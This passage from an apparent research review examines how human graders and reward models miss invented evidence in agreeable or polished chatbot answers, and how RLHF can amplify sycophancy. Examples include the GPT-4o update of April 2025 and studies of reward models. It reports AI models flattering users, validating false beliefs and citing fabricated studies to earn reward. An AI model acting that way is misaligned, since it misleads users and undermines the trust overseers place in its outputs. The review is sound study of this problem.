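Result B would match the selection task experiments, in which people looked for disproof mainly when they disliked a claim. If people showed Result C but still used more of the invented studies from answers they agreed with, it would mean that agreement led them to accept weaker evidence without changing how often they checked it.

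Even a clear difference could come from prior knowledge, because supporters of rent control may have good reasons to expect studies in its favour. To test for motive, the researchers could choose a topic that participants know little about and randomly assign them a side to argue before they see the answer, much as Little and Nunnari did with ballot propositions.

The experiment would also need many people, because so few open sources at all. If 12% opened an invented source in the version with no conclusion, about the rate at which people clicked on ChatGPT's references, and agreement cut that to 8%, the number needed in each group would be roughly

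n = 7.84 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

Detecting the difference with three groups would take about 2,600 participants, while Yazan and colleagues had 199 in total. This estimate assumes one observation per person and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

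## How human graders miss errors in agreeable or polished answers

AI companies collect people's judgments of chatbot answers to evaluate their models and to train new ones. A grader usually reads a user's prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better, which researchers call a preference label. Unlike someone asking a chatbot for help, a grader is supposed to look for faults, but seldom has much time to do so.

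Graders in two studies had too little time to open every source in a pair of heavily referenced answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, paid graders $1 to read a question and two answers, choose between them and explain the choice, a task the researchers expected to take three or four minutes. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had experts judge ten pairs each in about 20 minutes. Both were research projects, and commercial graders may work under different conditions.

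### Whose belief the answer matches

Suppose a prompt reads "Nuclear power has killed far more people than coal, hasn't it?" and one answer agrees, citing an invented death toll. That answer matches the belief in the prompt. It also suits the values of a grader who opposes nuclear power, but not of one who supports it.

People often treat these as one case, though they may have different causes. A grader may favour an answer that agrees with the user because agreement seems polite or helpful, whatever their own view of nuclear power. A grader who overlooks the invented figure because they want it to be true is acting more like the people in the saliva test. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with the prompt.

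The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

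Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them need not be a preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used HH-RLHF and two other datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The other, Community Alignment, records which of four answers people in five countries chose. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

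| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When answers differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. These results weaken the common explanation that models flatter users because graders generally like flattery.

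When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−2.3). Arena voters write their own prompts, so an answer that agrees with the prompt usually agrees with the voter. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

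People may be more lenient towards answers that support their own beliefs than towards those that support someone else's, which would explain this contrast. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain it. Arena voters may also enjoy being told they were right without fully believing it. The breakdown includes every category with more than 100 comparisons, so some figures may be imprecise.

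### Judging a persuasive falsehood without looking anything up

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether graders could recognize a false answer. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, five crowdworkers saw a prompt stating the misconception, a persuasive answer that agreed with it, and another that explained why it was wrong. The researchers asked which answer was better and told the workers not to check facts elsewhere.

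The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, those that an older model, Claude 2, rated more likely to be true. The false answers had an advantage because the researchers chose each one from 4,096 candidates using a reward model, a program that predicts which answers graders will prefer. They did not choose the corrections this way.

In the study, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher than a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right" for 95% of the misconceptions, and higher than a full explanation for 45% of the hardest ones. These figures are easy to mistake for results about people.

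The experiment shows that graders without access to sources can believe a well-argued falsehood. It provides little evidence about content that graders find agreeable, because the graders were not the users who supposedly held the beliefs. Some graders probably did think that the sun is yellow, but few people care what colour it is.

### Confident wording and planted errors

Graders can also trust an answer more because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models and the rest reference texts from existing datasets. A separate group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

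Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false. Their general impression of an answer's quality seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

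Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found fewer.

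Tone therefore seems to have moved the crowdworkers' threshold for accepting an answer in the wrong direction. Phillips and colleagues found that lurid wording made readers doubt a claim, so different kinds of style can have opposite effects. The main weakness of the crowdworker study is that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis also supplied the "expert" judgments.

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, deliberately varying the length, language mistakes and factual errors, and edited the results by hand. 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives some of the resulting ratings on the Elo system, borrowed from chess, in which a higher number means more wins.

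| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, so they are the closest to fabricated evidence. A single minor error hardly affected the preferences of either crowdworkers or experts. Under the Elo formula, the correct answer should beat the version with one minor error 52% of the time among crowdworkers and 54% among experts, counting a tie as half a win.

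Crowdworkers were not much better at catching major errors. They would be expected to prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. They even rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Many crowdworkers probably could have recognized that this was wrong, but read too quickly to notice or didn't care. Wu and Aji also had crowdworkers score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not significantly improve their judgments.

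The experts' ratings are less precise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. They also agreed with the crowdworkers barely more often than they would have by chance.

A later study used subtler material. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt and added factual errors to one. On average, three human graders chose the unaltered answer about 63% of the time, chose the one with planted errors about 19% of the time, and called the other 18% of pairs a tie. A simple AI judge based on GPT-4o also chose the unaltered answer 63% of the time, or 81% when it could search the web. Because the two answers in a pair were written separately, some graders may have noticed the errors and still preferred the flawed answer for its other qualities.

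### Two causes of a wrong label

A grader who chooses the flawed answer may have failed to see the error or may have given the answer too much credit for something else. General leniency doesn't explain the choice, because it benefits both answers equally. Let d be how much better the accurate answer seems because it is accurate, in the same units as d′, and let b be how much better the flawed answer seems because of its agreement or polish. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the chance that a grader prefers the flawed answer is

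Φ((b − d) ÷ √2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. If the graders in the study by Findeis and colleagues had no other reason to favour either answer, their 77% success rate would imply a d of about 1.04. If the flawed answer also sounded more confident, and this added 0.5 to its appeal, the share of graders preferring it would rise from 23% to 35%. The share would also rise to 35% if confidence had no effect but graders read less carefully, lowering d to 0.54.

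Researchers can test whether confidence or carelessness caused the errors by giving the confident tone to the accurate answer instead. About 86% of graders should then choose the accurate answer if confidence adds 0.5, but only 65% if the graders were merely careless.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Human graders can favour answers with citations even when the cited pages are irrelevant to the claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For some 800 conversations, an AI system also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations predicted votes with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones did so with a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim made no reliable difference.

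The voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking the sources, which fits how rarely chatbot users open references. But these are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar habit in a small group of evaluators. They treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed some factual errors.

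Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a set of 169 comparisons, graders with doctoral-level training also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

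So graders do not always reward more citations. The difference could come from the researchers' expertise, their access to the sources or the kind of question. But Hou and colleagues did not test whether the researchers would catch an invented paper. The competing answers in the larger dataset drew on the same retrieved documents, and a grader does not need to open a source to see that a citation doesn't match the reference list.

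### Cheerful and well-formatted answers

Public votes also depend on presentation. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its rankings for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the analysis to emojis and emotional tone. An AI classifier sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for style and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental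 version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

These figures measure what people like, and a voter can enjoy an enthusiastic answer while doubting its statistics. Arena also warns that cheerful answers may be better in ways the analysis didn't measure. The risk for error detection is indirect. If tone adds to an answer's appeal, it can outweigh an error that the voter noticed but thought unimportant, and the label will not show that the voter noticed it.

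### When reward models exaggerate what graders like

Some of the problem may come from the reward model rather than the graders. Developers train reward models on preference labels, then use them to score far more answers than people could read. If a reward model scores vague or flattering answers higher than people would, a chatbot trained with it may flatter users even though the graders never wanted it to.

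To compare human and model judgments, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping other qualities as similar as possible. The features were length, structure (use of lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers took the majority vote. They then ran the same pairs through four reward models and three chatbot judges.

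On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than half of the pairs, because the models favored both much more than people did. It was lowest for structure, at roughly 15%, because people also favored lists. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that showed more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a leading reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

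By contrast, people and the reward models both chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while the chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. This suggests that replacing human graders with AI ones could make flattery a bigger problem.

The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the individual sycophancy pairs, while two independent coin tosses would disagree 50% of the time. The similar overall rates therefore don't mean that the reward models had learned people's taste.

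Part of the bias may come from small preferences in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can turn slight preferences like these into strong ones.

Their study measured preference rather than error detection, because the rewritten answers contained no planted falsehoods. The sycophancy was also blatant. One example praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise. Sun and Wang found that compliments can make an agreeing chatbot seem less genuine. Graders who are indifferent to open flattery could still miss an invented source in an answer that agrees with the user without praising them.

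Researchers have also found that graders make more mistakes in judging a model's answers after developers train the model to win human approval.

### Graders' own values

There seems to be no published study of whether a match between an answer's slant and graders' politics or values affects how often they notice a planted error. One of the nearest studies, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), reports on 10,007 Americans who compared the political slant of answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made people more satisfied. People can therefore notice slant and mark an answer down for it, but the researchers planted no errors.

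Other work covers political statements rather than AI answers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examines which biases affect crowdworkers' judgments of whether such statements are true, using data that include the workers' political leanings. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites a 2018 study in which people coding political statements for research used party labels as a shortcut.

The claim that graders miss more errors in answers that suit their values is therefore an inference from research on how people judge headlines and arguments. It is plausible, but it might not hold for grading, which differs from reading the news in several ways.

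Pay is one difference between the headline experiments and grading. Small bonuses for correct answers reduced partisan bias in the experiments, but a grader on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for finding an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people the same whichever answer they chose, although they warned that they would not accept careless explanations.

That demand for an explanation could itself help, because in the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments thought more carefully. Other instructions could make graders' judgments worse. Graders told to choose as if they had written the prompt may take on the user's wishes too, much as people in Little and Nunnari's study leaned towards the side they knew they would have to argue. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that how much instructions affect graders'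 judgments is still an open empirical question.

Practice might teach graders that a fluent, agreeable answer can be wrong, but only if someone tells them which errors they missed. Without that feedback, experienced graders may become faster without getting better at finding errors.

Many graders also live far from the disputes they read about. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a figure that half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi. An invented statistic about American gun laws may have no bearing on their identity, but people who know little about a subject are less likely to recognise a suspicious number. Distance also does not guarantee neutrality. People favoured "Team Spain" minutes after joining it, and graders anywhere may care about religion, family or health.

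Some graders may have no settled opinion that an answer could appeal to. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record answers people made up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent graders, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If labels are this unstable, values may explain less of graders' behaviour than that of committed partisans reading headlines.

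A direct test would show graders from both parties two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, both answers would argue for the same side, and one would contain an invented statistic. Any credit for agreeing with the grader would then cancel out, so if graders chose the accurate answer less often when both answers took their side, that would mean they were examining those answers less well. In the second, the flawed answer would argue for the grader's side and the accurate one against it. If graders did well on the first kind and badly on the second, that would mean they could spot the invented statistic but were letting agreement outweigh it.

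## How graders' leniency enters a model's training

When graders prefer an answer that contains an invented figure, training on their labels can make a model produce more answers like it. The size of the increase depends on how strongly graders prefer such answers, how hard developers push the model towards high scores, and how often the model gave such answers before training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages of training. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on good example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One common reward signal is a reward model fitted to graders' preference labels. The whole method is called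 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From labels to rewards

Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The formula also works in reverse, so a known preference rate P implies a reward gap of ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

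Suppose users state a false belief, and graders choose between answers that agree, citing false evidence, and answers that correct it. If graders choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38), or about 0.5. This gap is the same whether the graders missed the false evidence or noticed it and liked the answer anyway.

### From rewards to answers

A model trained for reward alone may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore also penalise distance from the starting model, and try to maximise

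average reward − (1 ÷ β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β is the optimisation strength: a larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. The ideal solution reweights the starting model's answers:

new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × e^(β × reward)

In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), where β is the training strength. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 40% of the time, its odds are 0.67. Training at strength 1 multiplies them by 1.65 to give 1.10, a 52% chance of agreement. At strength 4 the multiplier is 7.39, and the chance is 83%. Graders who favour agreement in 62% of comparisons can produce a model that agrees far more often than that.

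| Starting agreement with the false belief | After training at strength 1 | After training at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% |

A model that is confident of the facts rarely gives the agreeing answer, so training has few chances to make that answer more common. Graders' leniency should matter most on questions where the model is already unsure, and graders often can't easily judge those questions either.

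### When agreement grows

Real answers don't fall into two groups with one score each. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a result that covers the general case. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, across the starting model's answers to a prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) ÷ average of e^(β × reward)

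The denominator is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when e^(β × reward) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for the others. With the example's figures at strength 1, the covariance is 0.156 and the denominator is 1.26. Their ratio is 0.124, the same rise from 40% to 52%.

When optimisation is weak, the result reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

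where p is the starting rate of agreement and the reward gap is the difference between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. This gives 12 percentage points at strength 1, which is nearly right. At strength 4 it gives 48 points, when the true rise is 43.

The simple form can also get the direction wrong. Exponentiation weights the highest rewards very heavily, so Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome under strong optimisation. A convincing fabrication could be one of them. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers only assert the false belief and get 0, while the tenth cites an invented trial that graders find very persuasive and gets 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5, less than the correcting ones.

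In this made-up case, agreement falls from 40% to 39% at strength 0.1. At strength 1, it rises to 79%, and the share of all answers that cite the invented trial rises from 4% to 75%. The graders don't favor agreement in general, since they prefer a correction to a bare assertion 73% of the time. But answers that cite the invented trial fool them, so training makes those answers more common.

### Which leanings change the reward

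Shapira and colleagues also worked out which grader preferences create a reward gap. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they convert the chance that graders choose the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the graders' preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap, and weak optimisation increases agreement whenever the average is above zero.

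Even if graders choose agreement more often than not, the reward may not favour it. For example, they might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairings, and 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing is absurd. Overall they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. If the formula fits the graders' preferences poorly, the sign of the average reliably shows which answer the reward favours only when the leaning is large compared with the error of fit.

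Graders' leniency favors answers that agree with the user, whatever the user believes. It can raise the reward for agreeing with someone who exaggerates the dangers of nuclear power and also for agreeing with someone who denies them, so balancing the prompts between political sides would not remove it. Graders' own political preferences, by contrast, can partly cancel out if partisans from both sides judge the same answers.

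Shapira and colleagues conjecture that graders' preference for agreement is strongest when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share any misconception in it. Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement with invalid personal and moral claims much more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, which fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it.

### Errors that graders share

Hiring more graders reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but not of a leaning the graders share. Suppose two answers are equally good, so ideal graders would split evenly. If the only errors are random slips, 100 labels will typically land within about 5 percentage points of an even split, and 10,000 labels within half a point. If graders also share a 3-point leaning towards one answer, more labels will bring the average closer to 53% for that answer instead of 50%.

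*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows how a leaning among some graders affects a model's training. If working conditions shift preferences by 15 points in 20% of labels, the overall shift is 3 points. An even split then becomes 53–47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. In the earlier example, that gap would raise agreement from 40% to 52% at strength 4.

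Graders' errors can also be correlated, for instance because a team works from the same instructions. The effective number of independent graders is then the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation within it. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 graders count as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation directly among preference graders. Correlation within teams makes the average grade less precise but doesn't create a leaning, and graders who work independently can still share one. Companies that check quality by comparing graders with each other will miss a shared leaning, because those graders agree.

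Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that graders' emotional state is one source of such a leaning. They hypothesize that people under sustained distress come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice, but they have no data yet. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Experiments with headlines have also produced mixed results on whether mood affects how well people tell true ones from false ones.

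The hypothesis makes testable predictions. Graders' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content, though only someone with access to individual graders' records could check that. The finished model's validating style should be strongest in answers about grief or loneliness and nearly absent from answers to factual questions. Under the hypothesis, a model trained only to sound warm would instead be warmer everywhere.

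Their audit plan uses 200 prompts in four equal groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral information, and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal. The auditors would collect at least five answers per prompt and measure features such as the ratio of sentences that validate the user to sentences that offer help. A planned pilot would run the audit on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a clear pattern would not establish the cause, because a developer may have made the model emotionally engaging on purpose.

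### Tests on reward models and open models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using prompts about trivia and common misconceptions. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and said they thought so but weren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models.

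Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrective answers had it on the rest. The researchers next had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. The reward models were also small compared with commercial systems.

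Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge this more directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy in three open models at each published stage of training. The table shows the scores just before and just after the developers trained on preference labels.

| Percentage of sycophantic answers | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned a correct answer when the user objected | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
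| Agreed with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protected the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers. These findings are evidence against the common view that graders' preferences are the main reason models flatter people. They are consistent with the covariance result, which allows training to move agreement in either direction.

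The study provides less evidence about human graders than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training. Yang and colleagues add that frontier models wrote much of the example data for these systems. Those models had also gone through preference training, so graders' leniency could have entered through the examples. All three systems are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

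### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

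OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

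Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

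The people giving the thumbs-up had usually written the prompts themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to reward agreement most. Users in the trial then approved of the resulting model, so the check before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also wrote about flattery and emotional validation, and didn't report whether the model invented more evidence.

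An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of user approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave this reward, and randomly assigned each user to one.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
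|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The model became more cheerful, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye for no reason, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Han and colleagues also found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, so an invented fact that a user believes could receive the same reward as a true one.

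### Rewards that correct for agreement or avoid graders

If the leaning is known, developers can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty, λ, on answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate is

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(M₁ ÷ M₀)

or zero if that is negative. M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. In the 62% example, λ is 0.5 at either strength, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 40%. The researchers proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing the increase, but they haven't tested it in training. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement even when the user only hints at a belief.

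The penalty has another weakness with fabricated evidence, because it depends only on whether an answer agrees, not on how the answer supports its position. In the example with the invented trial, a penalty of 1.76 at strength 1 would bring agreement back down to 40%, but 94% of the agreeing answers would still cite the trial. Those answers would make up 38% of all answers, compared with 4% before training.

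In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty for sycophancy. They built a reward from separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and estimated each behaviour's initial weight from rankings made by AI models instead of people. With these weights, the reward still favoured sycophancy, so replacing human graders with AI ones did not remove the problem. After the researchers changed the reward to penalise sycophancy, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of the training.

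Rewards from software tests or proof checkers keep graders' leniency out of training, since an answer earns nothing for pleasing a grader. They suit only tasks with checkable results, which excludes most essays and advice. They also don't guarantee a less agreeable model. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during the final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards and followed training on preference labels.

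Developers disclose little about how much human labels still matter. In 2025 OpenAI said that its reward signals reflected, among other things, whether answers were correct and whether users liked them. OpenAI's summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data and "human-generated text" alongside public data and data from partners. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material, and the models' system card has a section on crowd workers. These broad categories don't show how many preference labels went into a model, who supplied them or how much they counted relative to other rewards.

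## What gets people to check congenial claims

Penalizing a model for agreeing with users can make it agree less often, but the answers that still agree may cite invented trials, which a grader has to catch before those answers earn a high reward. Remedies can make people more suspicious, make checking easier or change how people judge what they find. Few of the experiments on these remedies included graders, and hardly any varied whether the evidence was congenial to the person judging it.

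### Specific warnings

General warnings that chatbots make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues found specific warnings more promising. In one study they reviewed, people using AI for tasks in three domains caught more of its errors after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. A chatbot could also flag any answer that agrees with the user's view, but no published study seems to have tested such a warning.

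Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), but it could backfire when the AI's answer is congenial. In the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people grew more confident when an AI agreed with the choice they had just made.

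Small payments for accuracy reduced partisan bias in the headline experiments. When people judged whether a claim was true the first time they saw it, repetition increased their belief in it much less. Hiding their feelings had no effect. The participants were members of the public judging headlines or short claims, not graders.

### Full articles, passages and explanations

A suspicious reader still has to consult the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting it. They gave 162 Americans 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, with about 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third read a second AI's explanation of the answer.

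Overall accuracy did not differ reliably, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were correct. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from these overall figures, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong, so they and the signal detection scores are approximate.

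| What people could consult | Average time for a correct judgment | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
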